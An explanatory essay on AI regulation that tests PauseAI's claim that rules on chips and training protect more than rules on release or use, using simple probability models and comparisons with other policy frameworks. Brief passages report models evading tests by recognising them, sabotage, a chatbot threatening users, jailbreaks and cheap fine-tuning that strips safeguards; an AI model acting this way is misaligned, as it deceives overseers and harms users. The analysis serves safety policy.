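# Regulating AI along the development pipeline: whether earlier intervention gives stronger safety

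## The four stages and the claim made about them

The AI development pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns computer chips and algorithms into an AI model people can use. Governments can regulate any step. They can control who buys the chips, limit the computation used to produce a model, decide which models may reach the public, or punish people who use a model to do harm. The campaign group PauseAI argues that how much safety a rule can provide depends largely on which step it targets. Its *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* states, "The later in the pipeline we regulate, the higher the risks we face."

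PauseAI is an international movement that wants governments to stop the development of ever more powerful general-purpose AI, at least until somebody knows how to make it safe. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. In 2026 two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, reported in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it had run for three years on under $600,000, had a presence in more than 15 countries and had drawn 300 people to its largest protest, in London. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* that the French group Pause IA had called a march for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty.

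The page on the four levels is undated, but it most likely appeared between the spring of 2023 and May 2024. It mentions AutoGPT, a program released that spring, and an old copy of PauseAI's website, apparently from before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, already lists the page.

### One model, from chip to user

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is old, but PauseAI has long used it as a yardstick, and its path through the pipeline is typical.

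AI development starts with chips. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 consisted of 25,000 A100 chips, designed by the American company Nvidia, at $10,000 each. That comes to $250 million, excluding buildings and electricity. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces roughly 90% of modern AI chips, and for the best of them it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. OpenAI did not have to buy the chips itself because it trained GPT-4 in the data centres of Microsoft, a cloud provider, which means that it rents out computing power to other firms.

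The computing power used to train or run a model is called *compute*. Training compute is counted in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia A100 chip can do up to 312 trillion of these per second, though a third of that is more realistic in a large job. At that rate, 25,000 A100s take about 45 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 with 25 zeros), the threshold PauseAI proposes. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a data centre's capacity into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The H100 succeeded the A100 and is about three times as fast, so the 25,000 A100s used for GPT-4 equal roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents.

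Chips are useless without algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and works. The most important one is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models have used since. Better algorithms make models more capable with the same compute. PauseAI gives the example of ALBERT, a Transformer model that outperformed an earlier one, BERT, with one-eighteenth as many parameters.

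A *training run* is the computation that produces a model's parameters from data. The program guesses the next piece of a text, checks the guess against the real text, and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the next guess will be slightly better. It repeats this through an enormous quantity of writing. The result is a file of numbers, the *weights*. The weights are the model, so anyone with a copy can run it without the original data and on far fewer chips than the training took. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model. Lawmakers mostly use thresholds to single out *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

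A model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy and share it. In March 2023, Meta's model LLaMA appeared online, although Meta had shared it only with researchers. Jason Matheny, president of the American research organisation RAND, said later that year that at least two of the researchers had abused Meta's trust and posted it. Meta was unable to remove it from the internet.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it to the public seven months later. During a gap like this, a developer carries out *pre-release evaluation*, testing the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Red teams do part of this testing by acting as attackers and trying to make the model misbehave. The developer's staff may also use the model in their own work. This *internal use* can start long before release, or continue without the model ever being released.

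*Release* means making a model available outside its developer. Many sources, including PauseAI's, call this "deployment". OpenAI released GPT-4 without giving away the weights, so users send questions to a data centre and get back only the answers. The developer of an *open-weight model* lets anyone download the weights. In both cases, somebody has to run the model to get outputs, which is called *inference* and also takes compute. Users can also change a model they have received by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, which can be done without the other model's weights.

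Everything nearer to the chips in this sequence is *upstream*, and everything nearer to the end user *downstream*.

### The four levels

PauseAI cuts the sequence into four stages and gives each a level of regulation.

| Level | What the rules cover | Example rules | Who must comply | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use | Ban programs such as AutoGPT that let a model act on its own; ban dangerous instructions | Users, potentially millions of them | Safety depends on every user obeying; "very low" protection |
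| 2 | Release | Require red-teaming before release; forbid the release or open-sourcing of models with dangerous capabilities | The models' creators | Dangerous training runs still happen, so accidents, leaks and rogue AI inside the lab remain possible |
| 3 | Training runs | Demand proof of safety before training; cap the FLOP, perhaps for fine-tuning too; license large runs; ban dangerous or copyrighted training data | The models' creators | The hardware and algorithms still circulate, so safety depends on creators acting responsibly |
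| 4 | Hardware and algorithms | Limit the distribution of training chips; forbid the publication of new training architectures | Not stated; by implication chip makers and sellers, and researchers | Nothing named |

PauseAI's page numbers the stages in reverse order, with level 1 as the last stage of the pipeline and level 4 as the first. Most other authors start counting from the chips, so their numbering runs in the opposite direction.

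PauseAI's claim can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that each further level adds protection to the ones below it. The wording for level 4 fits this reading, since PauseAI describes what happens when governments "also" regulate hardware and algorithms. This version is hard to dispute but not very informative, because more working rules stop more dangerous models, if one ignores the rules' drawbacks. The stronger reading is that an upstream rule does more for safety than a downstream rule would, so a government that can only do a few things well should intervene early. PauseAI's conclusion points toward this reading. PauseAI writes that the two downstream levels "do not offer much protection" against existential risk, while preventing dangerous training runs and regulating hardware and algorithms are "far more reliable". The stronger reading is the one worth testing, because it could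 be false.

PauseAI also uses "safety" in a narrow sense. Its page begins with scientists' warnings of human extinction, and it ranks the levels by how well regulation at each would guard against that danger. A ban on selling chips to careless laboratories may well do more to prevent extinction than any rule for users. The same ban would not necessarily help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program, and PauseAI does not claim that it would.

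In the table, PauseAI names a gap at each of the first three levels but none at the fourth, although it concedes in general terms that the framework is imperfect and that some rules, such as legal liability for developers, could sit at several levels. Level 4 includes both chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and architectures, which are ideas that a few researchers can write up in a dozen pages. In its material on the pause, PauseAI acknowledges that software is harder to control because people can easily copy and share information, but it cites the ban on child sexual abuse images as evidence that states can outlaw information. The case for chip controls does not extend to algorithms merely because both are at level 4.

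### Where PauseAI's own demand sits

PauseAI does not ask for level 4 first. Its central demand is a pause on training, which is level 3.

PauseAI (2024) called in October 2024 for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Four months later, PauseAI (2025) changed the wording to "the most powerful general AI systems". Under the newer version, a model falls under the ban if it meets any one of three conditions: more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on that exam, so the threshold is still at about GPT-4's level, although the wording no longer names it. Developers have since released many models that score above 86%, including open-weight ones, so a pause at this threshold would now stop the training of new models but leave the existing ones available.

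The ban would still allow developers to train general systems whose safety they can guarantee, as well as narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI also wants an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need this agency's approval for training runs above a much lower size limit. The example limit is 1 billion parameters, which is a thousandth of the limit for the ban and small enough for a model to run on a laptop.

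The other levels are secondary. At level 2 the agency would approve each release after tests for dangerous capabilities, though PauseAI adds that such tests are not enough on their own. Hardware matters mainly for checking that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. Governments would track chips, inspect data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity consumption and reward whistleblowers. Proper level 4 rules appear only under long-term policy. Training gets cheaper every year, and PauseAI expects that a potentially superintelligent model might one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware. For that day it suggests limits on how powerful chips may become and on what researchers may publish, including methods that improve a model when it is already running. Level 1 is almost absent. The proposal would make developers liable for crimes that people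 commit with their systems, but it contains no rules for users.

The organisation that ranks hardware and algorithms as the safest place to regulate mostly wants to use hardware to enforce a rule about training. A limit on training is pointless if nobody can check it, and chips are what inspectors can count. This suggests that the levels work more as parts of one arrangement than as steps that each replace the one below. The reasons for leading with the pause are also partly political. Da Rui and Fournes describe it as an instrument, not the end goal, and argue that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". They hope to end up with a treaty against training the most capable systems, with means of verification and a standing body to enforce it. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* puts the demand more broadly, as a global halt to frontier AI development. Read literally, that would include a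 good deal of research that a limit on large training runs would not affect.

### Other ways to cut the pipeline

The division into four stages is arbitrary. Matheny had proposed three in a Washington Post opinion piece in August 2023, *Here's a simple way to regulate powerful AI models* (2023): hardware, training and deployment. In his testimony to the US Senate that March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he had already recommended that the government treat high-performance chips as critical infrastructure and consider tracking where they go.

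GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) describes Matheny's proposals. A federal regulator would track and license large concentrations of AI chips. Developers would have to assess a model's risky capabilities during training. After training, the regulator or an outside evaluator would review the model, and nobody could release a dangerous one until its safety was assured. Matheny proposed no rules for the use stage, which makes sense given his worry that a stolen or leaked model could spread across the world permanently. The useful moments to act all come before that. He wanted oversight of all three earlier stages and did not rank them.

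Matheny's scheme includes cloud providers, which PauseAI's four levels leave out. He would have them identify their customers, as banks do, so that they notice when somebody tries to rent enough computing power to train an advanced model. PauseAI's example for level 4 is a limit on the *distribution* of chips. A developer that rents computing power, as OpenAI has from Microsoft, never receives the chips, so a rule about who may receive them would not affect it unless the rule also covered the cloud provider. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank on security policy, divides the upstream end more finely, into chip-making equipment, chips, data centres, training and trained models. PauseAI treats three of these places to intervene as half of one level. However, the CNAS list does not cover how people use the trained model.

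The most detailed division is by actor. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) distinguish seven groups: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, "complementary and enabling platforms", and end users. One company can belong to several groups. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and offers them to the public as Gemini.

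Some of these groups are hard to find in PauseAI's scheme. Data suppliers have no place of their own. PauseAI would forbid developers to train on certain data, but a rule could equally bind whoever collects or sells it. Platforms are also missing, although the American TAKE IT DOWN Act requires them, rather than the model's user or developer, to remove sexual deepfakes once notified. Application deployers matter most for PauseAI's argument. These are businesses that build a product on a model, often somebody else's, and they have little to do with "deployment" in PauseAI's sense. On a four-level scheme, a hospital that runs a medical chatbot on a bought-in model counts as a user, along with potentially millions of others whose number makes level 1 look so weak. But a hospital is easy to locate, has a licence it could lose and has lawyers who read regulations, so a rule for hospitals does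 not face the same difficulty as a rule for every individual user.

PauseAI's scheme has its own advantages over Curl and Rozenshtein's map of actors. The map shows the model developer only once, whereas PauseAI separates training a model from releasing it, which makes clear that a model can leak or do damage in the months between. The map also has no separate group for researchers who publish new algorithms.

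Some sources do not use a sequence of stages. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says AI needs data, labour, uses and hardware to grow. It is the only source that treats labour as something that could be withheld. Developers need all four at once, so the four cannot be ranked by how early they come. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would regulate large developers as companies instead of attaching legal duties to particular models or uses. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so there would be few such companies to supervise.

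PauseAI's ranking of the stages is thus much less common than the stages themselves. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the pipeline from chip to user in nearly the same way but reach a different conclusion. They sort harms into six kinds, including disinformation, biased decisions, security threats and psychological damage, and advise lawmakers to decide which harm they mean and then find the actor best placed to prevent it. That may be the chip maker if the concern is a foreign laboratory beyond the reach of any court, but for a deepfake in an election campaign it is more likely someone closer to the user.

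## Why acting earlier should protect more

PauseAI gives a different reason for almost every level of its ranking. At the bottom it cites the number of users, and at the top it argues that controls on hardware and algorithms would make training a dangerous model "not just illegal, but also very difficult". Other authors add that nobody can take back a model's weights once people have copied them, and that tests late in the pipeline can miss dangers. These separate arguments don't all favour the same stage.

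Much of this already appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. It named three problems with frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone expecting or noticing them (the "unexpected capabilities problem"). Developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model (the "deployment safety problem"). Models spread quickly, through open release, theft or imitation, to people regulators cannot reach (the "proliferation problem"). PauseAI uses similar premises to rank the stages, whereas *Frontier AI Regulation* concluded that regulators should intervene during development, at release and afterwards.

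### Fewer actors have to obey

The argument from numbers is the easiest to make precise. Suppose a rule binds n actors, and each breaks it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that everybody obeys is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of a violation is 4.9% for 5 actors, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000. For a million users to have the same 4.9% chance of a violation as five actors, p would have to be about one in twenty million.

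*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses the same formula to show that a harmful project can go ahead even if nobody has bad intentions. In its model, several agents can each start a project, and each wants to do so only if it benefits everyone. Each agent estimates the project's value with random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the errors, a single agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

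More than four companies train frontier models, so a small number of actors is not enough for safety. If each laboratory has a substantial chance p of misjudging whether its next model is dangerous, even five laboratories are too many. The formula therefore supports PauseAI only if p is also small.

The probability of a violation, p, need not be the same at every stage. Most users don't want to build a weapon or release an autonomous program, while a laboratory that could overtake its rivals by starting a forbidden training run has billions of dollars to gain. With invented numbers, five laboratories that each have a 20% chance of violating the rules produce at least one violation 67% of the time, compared with 63% for a hundred actors at 1% each. p also varies among users. If ten people out of a million are determined to cause a disaster and each has an even chance of getting past the rules,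 at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time, even if the other 999,990 behave well. The risk depends on how many people are both willing and able to do the damage, and the total number of users is a poor guide to that.

Independence is also doubtful, particularly for laboratories. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, went further in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its earlier safety policy set out capability levels, the safeguards each would require, and a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge, partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

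The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. It now makes some commitments conditional on confidence that other relevant developers are doing the same.

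The 4.9% chance of at least one violation assumes that the five laboratories act independently. If they always acted alike, it would fall to 1%, but any violation would involve all five. The companies' statements suggest instead that a first violation would make others more likely. The chance of a first violation would still be 4.9%, but it would be much less likely to remain the only one. This partly supports PauseAI's case. A company that would hold back if it were sure its rivals would too has a reason to break a voluntary promise, and a law enforced on everyone would remove that reason. A binding rule could therefore lower p for all the laboratories at once, which no rule could do for a million strangers with nothing in common.

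The formula also treats every violation as equally bad. A user who talks a chatbot into writing an abusive message breaks a rule, but the damage is small and the police can deal with it afterwards. A laboratory that trains a model able to help make biological weapons commits a far more serious violation, although it hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. For ordinary harms, the better measure is the expected total harm, which is the number of actors times the average number of violations per actor times the average harm per violation. At least one driver is almost certain to speed on any motorway, but traffic law is still useful. The chance of *at least one* violation is the right measure only when a single violation can do catastrophic and permanent damage. PauseAI is concerned with that kind of damage, so the measure is fair for its purpose. But if future models make a single user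 capable of such damage, the user's violation is as bad as the laboratory's, and the same measure counts against any policy that lets those models reach users at all.

Intervening earlier also does not always mean regulating fewer actors. A handful of companies make the best chips, but a ban on publishing new training architectures would have to cover every researcher who might think of one, which is many more people than run frontier laboratories.

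### Harm before release, and copies nobody can recall

A model can have large effects before it is released, and a rule that applies at release cannot prevent them. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as their main reason for thinking that governments might need to license development as well as release. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or an employee can leak it. Developers also let paid testers and their own staff use models before the public can, which blurs the line between development and release. Some models may never reach the public, because the developer only wants what they produce, such as inventions it can sell.

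Licences at the development stage are unusual, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents where the object itself is dangerous before anyone sells it. An experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate before it may fly, even for testing. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues imagined a similar licence for frontier models, which would require a developer to show, before a new training run, that it can protect the weights from theft and has assessed the risks. Such a licence would regulate how developers train powerful models without forbidding them to do so, which makes it much milder than PauseAI's cap.

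In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků describes two ways a laboratory could end up with a dangerous model it never meant to release. Researchers might build one deliberately to improve their safety methods, much as virologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Or they might try to make a more capable model and find out from their own tests that it is dangerous. In either case, the laboratory can decide not to release the model, or a law can forbid the release, but the file still exists and could leak. Janků gives the leak of Meta's LLaMA as an example.

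The damage from a leak is hard to undo because copying a model is much cheaper than training it. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that in 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run. Many more people could therefore misuse such a model than could have made it. A leak multiplies n, because a rule must then restrain everyone with a copy instead of a few developers. The arguments from irreversibility and from numbers therefore support each other here.

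In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argue that when a risk grows exponentially, as an epidemic can, an early response may achieve much more than a late one. The comparison with model weights is imperfect because a file does not copy itself, but people can spread it faster than any court can act.

Irreversibility is a weaker argument against releasing a model if the developer keeps the weights. A developer that runs the model in its own data centre can change the filters, block an account or withdraw the model entirely, but nobody can recall copies of the weights that others hold. The argument therefore supports strict rules on open-weight release and security against theft, but it does not by itself show that governments must forbid the training run.

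Imitating a model is harder to stop than copying it. Anderljung and colleagues collected cases, which they did not present as typical, of how quickly others caught up with a new model without having its weights. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and by December DeepMind had apparently developed Gopher, which outperformed it. Other researchers took about two years to publish a program similarly capable to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In March 2023 a Stanford group spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by distillation, fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, though later research suggested that models made this way do not match the larger model they imitate.

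In all these cases, a government can forbid the release of the original model and still face the same capability from another developer a year or two later. A rule about training would restrict the imitator too, but only if the imitator is within the government's jurisdiction and the imitation is large enough to notice.

### Tests that come late and still miss things

Developers and governments have mostly relied on pre-release evaluation, and Janků's essay mainly lists ways it can fail. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite extensive testing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and tried to seduce others. A safe model can also become dangerous later, when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to tools. Janků cites research in which a few harmful training examples removed a model's safeguards, which could cost as little as $200. A model that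 keeps learning after release may also change so much that the original test results no longer apply.

His most serious worry is that a capable enough model could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. There were only early signs of this when he wrote. Anthropic treats it as a practical difficulty in its July 2026 policy, where it says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendations against sabotage by AI systems, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

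Competition makes all of this worse, according to Janků. He compares it to the situation before Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018, when engineers disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' vehicles. He wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to demand safety guarantees before development begins.

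This argument has a gap. If tests on a finished model miss dangers, an assessment before training has even less to go on, because there is no model to test. Anderljung and colleagues report that a model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more compute and data, while particular abilities can improve suddenly, though they acknowledge a dispute about how real these jumps are. A regulator who knows the size of a planned training run can therefore estimate roughly how well the model will predict text, but can say much less about whether it will be good at designing a virus. Some abilities emerge only once many people use the model. For instance, users discovered that language models solve problems better when told to think step by step. Anderljung and colleagues call gradual release a key catalyst for learning what models can do.

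The failure of tests suggests that regulators may have to decide without judging the danger, not that they can judge it better at an earlier stage. A cap on compute, for example, forbids all training runs above a certain size, including harmless ones, because nobody can identify the dangerous ones in advance. This may well be reasonable when one mistake could be fatal.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) considers whether the law should intervene before an act, after the act, or only after it has caused harm. Later intervention becomes more attractive the less the state knows about the danger of an act compared with the people who commit it, since actual harm is evidence of danger. For example, if officials don't know how risky it is to leave a live wire exposed, they do better to penalise the injury than to guess at a fine for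 exposing the wire. Shavell does not discuss AI, but by this reasoning, ignorance about a new model's abilities would be an argument against acting early. However, the argument depends on there still being someone to punish and something to repair after the harm occurs.

### Difficult as well as illegal

Shavell's analysis of punishment gives PauseAI more support. Sanctions work badly if the state cannot catch the offender or the offender cannot pay. In his example, an act benefits the person who does it by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so its expected cost to society, 100, is greater than the benefit. A penalty that applies only after harm deters only people with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 equals the benefit. A penalty that is certain to follow the act itself deters anyone with assets of at least 50. An AI company that risks a catastrophe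 larger than its own worth is like the person who cannot pay, and after an extinction there would be no court to punish it. Where sanctions fail altogether, Shavell recommends physical prevention, such as putting a fence around a reservoir if polluters are hard to catch.

Limiting chips is the fence in PauseAI's analogy. It makes a developer less able to break the rules, whereas a ban on training makes it less likely to want to. A laboratory willing to break the law still needs the hardware, so a shortage of chips restrains it. This differs from the argument about numbers.

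However, Shavell uses "early" to mean early relative to the harmful act, while PauseAI uses it to mean upstream in the pipeline. A legislator could write a rule for training that only fines the developer afterwards, and a provider can physically prevent some misuse at the use stage by filtering requests or closing accounts. Users still find ways around such filters, which Anderljung and colleagues regarded as an unsolved technical problem. Preventive controls are possible at any stage, but those on chips are probably harder to get around than those on a chatbot.

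Otto Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, extends the argument about unwilling actors to every possible developer. In August 2023 he wrote, in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, that humanity is safe only if no one ever builds a powerful AI with dangerous goals. He argues that alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, is not enough, because one company's safe AI does not stop another company from building an unsafe one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed to solve this problem with a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence does something drastic to stop all later dangerous ones. The usual example is melting every graphics chip in the world. Since no leading laboratory seemed to be planning such an act, Barten concluded that only global regulation of hardware or data could keep everyone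 from building a dangerous AI. He adds that if regulation can deny advanced AI to almost everyone, it can also deny it to the leading laboratories, which would amount to a pause.

The formula for violations shows how demanding "ever" is. If five laboratories each violate with probability 1% per year, the chance of at least one violation is 4.9% in the first year and about 40% over ten. Cheaper training would raise these chances further by increasing n. This favours controls that don't rely on good will, as Barten wants, but even a small failure rate in those controls becomes serious if they have to last for generations.

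Readers of Barten's post disputed the premise that safe AI cannot protect anyone from unsafe AI. One commenter argued that an aligned AI with a head start could build so much industry, some of it in space, and such strong defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks that a later hostile AI would have no chance. Barten doubted that people would let any AI, even an aligned one, grow that powerful, and added that an AI might be able to take over the world before any AI could build these defences. He accepted that such protection was possible in general and listed "defense > offense" as one of three solutions, but he bet against it.

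Another commenter objected that an authority strong enough to prevent dangerous AI forever would itself be dangerous. Barten replied that the laboratories' plans to keep everyone else from having such AI require almost the same regulation. That is a fair answer to the laboratories, but it doesn't answer people who are worried about both plans.

Barten later supported a less absolute policy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and recommended a conditional treaty. Barten explained in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* that states would pause AI once government safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable. The pause is an early intervention, but it depends on evidence that would have to come largely from tests on models that already exist.

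### When the position of a barrier matters

None of these arguments shows how much a rule's position in the pipeline matters compared with its quality. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. A risk leads to human extinction only if it starts a catastrophe, the catastrophe becomes global, and the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery. The probability of extinction is p = c · g · e, where c is the probability of the first step, and g and e are the probabilities of the second and third steps, each given that the previous step has happened.

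The same multiplication works for the AI pipeline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that somebody trains a dangerous model, a 50% chance that the model then reaches the public, and a 20% chance that a user of the released model causes a disaster. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. A rule that halves either the first or the last probability lowers the total to 2.5%. As long as all harm has to pass through every stage, equally effective barriers reduce the risk by the same amount at any stage.

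A barrier's position starts to matter when some of the harm arises before release. Let s be the share of expected harm that arises this early, through theft, accidents or internal use, and let e now be a barrier's effectiveness, the share of the harm reaching it that it prevents. A barrier at release prevents none of the early harm and a share e of the rest, so s + (1 − s)(1 − e) remains. If s is 0.3 and e is 0.9, 37% of the harm remains. A training barrier of the same effectiveness acts on all the harm and leaves only 10%. But a training barrier that is only 60% effective leaves 40%, slightly more than the release barrier. The two are equal when the training barrier is 63% effective, which is 0.7 × 0.9.

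The result depends heavily on s, as the following invented values show. The release barrier is 90% effective in every row.

| Share of harm before release (s) | Harm left by the release barrier | Effectiveness a training barrier needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 19% | 81% |
| 30% | 37% | 63% |
| 60% | 64% | 36% |

Someone who expects disaster mainly from an AI that escapes its own laboratory will set s high, and should prefer even a mediocre training rule to an excellent release rule. If their worry is instead terrorists using a public chatbot, they will set s low and have little reason to care about the order of the stages. Much of the disagreement about early regulation is about the value of s, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

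The model overstates the benefit of early rules in one respect, because it assumes that all harm passes through the training barrier. A new cap on training has no effect on models that people have already downloaded, or on developers outside the regulator's reach. If 30% of the harm bypasses the training rule in this way, a training barrier that is 90% effective against the rest leaves 37% of the harm, the same as the release barrier.

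### Adding rules or choosing between them

If the levels are cumulative, as on the weaker reading of PauseAI's claim, we can use the simple model to calculate how much a further rule adds. With the training barrier at 60%, the release barrier at 90% and s at 0.3, the training rule alone leaves 40% of the harm and the release rule alone leaves 37%. Together they leave 0.4 × 0.37, or about 15%, if they fail independently. The gain is smaller if developers who evade one rule also tend to evade the other, but adding a rule normally still reduces harm unless one rule weakens the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment. Anderljung and colleagues feared that badly designed rules for AI development could similarly burden safety research.

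Many proposals would regulate several stages at once. In *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, the Institute for Law & AI describes a scheme called "AI Oversight", under which the US government would track and license the hardware for frontier systems and the creation of those systems, and would license their dissemination. An article in Lawfare argues that societies handle most safety-critical technologies by regulating development, deployment and use together. It matches measures to harms, with watermarks to counter misinformation, for example, and access limited to vetted researchers for systems that could identify new pathogens. These proposals don't require ranking the stages, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a reason not to concentrate on one. The first improvements at any stage tend to be the cheapest, so a government with a large enough budget will usually do best to spend some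 of it on every stage.

The stronger reading treats the levels as alternatives. In the simple model, a government that has to choose should pick the training rule only if that rule's effectiveness exceeds (1 − s) times that of the release rule. An early rule can therefore be somewhat less effective than a late one and still be the better choice, but only within that limit. The condition applies to each rule separately, whatever its level. Suppose a ban on publishing new architectures prevented only 20% of the harm because researchers kept sharing their ideas in private. It would leave 80% of the harm, more than twice as much as the release barrier in the example, even though it acts at the start of the pipeline.

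## Chips and algorithms

Algorithms lack most of the features that make chips attractive to regulators, although PauseAI puts the two on the same level. There is also much more evidence about controlling chips, because the United States has been trying since October 2022 to keep the best ones out of China.

### Why chips are easier to control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the standard case for regulating compute. They argued that it has four useful properties:

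- **Detectable.** Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power.
- **Excludable.** A seller can refuse to hand over a chip. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, because people can copy them at almost no cost.
- **Quantifiable.** Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform.
- **Concentrated.** A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain.

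Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer resources towards particular projects, or to enforce a ban. The paper's 19 authors, some of them from OpenAI, disagree about which of these uses would be desirable. They also note that no chip policy can cover every risk, because some specialised models, for example in military use, could be dangerous although they need little compute.

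The supply chain is still very concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) lists its narrowest points. Barten also argued in 2023 for global regulation of hardware or data. Frontier AI chips depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. They also need advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates too, and high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A government coalition that wanted to halt production of new AI chips would therefore have to deal with only a handful of companies.

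The chips that already exist are more scattered. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Less is known about which buildings house the chips. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of them, or about three million, though the group was working from public sources and looking only for big sites.

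### Following a chip from factory to data centre

Proposals for chip regulation often mix tools that governments already use with tools that nobody has built. Samar Ansari of the University of Chester tried to separate them in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rated 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Mechanisms "in need of research" are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

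*Export controls* apply at the point of sale. A government bans companies from selling chips above a certain performance to certain countries or buyers without a licence. The controls can also cover the machines that make chips. Such controls are in force today, but they only work if somebody can tell where a chip goes after the sale, and the controls don't provide that information.

A *chip registry* would help with this. Each chip would get an identifier at the factory, and its owners would have to report every transfer until it is destroyed, much as nuclear operators account for their uranium. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made relatively advanced chips in 2023. But a registry relies on owners' reports, so it can't confirm where a chip actually is.

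*Location checks* test whether a chip is where it is supposed to be. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks cause delays too, so the method needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. A software version is feasible in the near term, but a version built into the hardware that could resist serious tampering needs more research.

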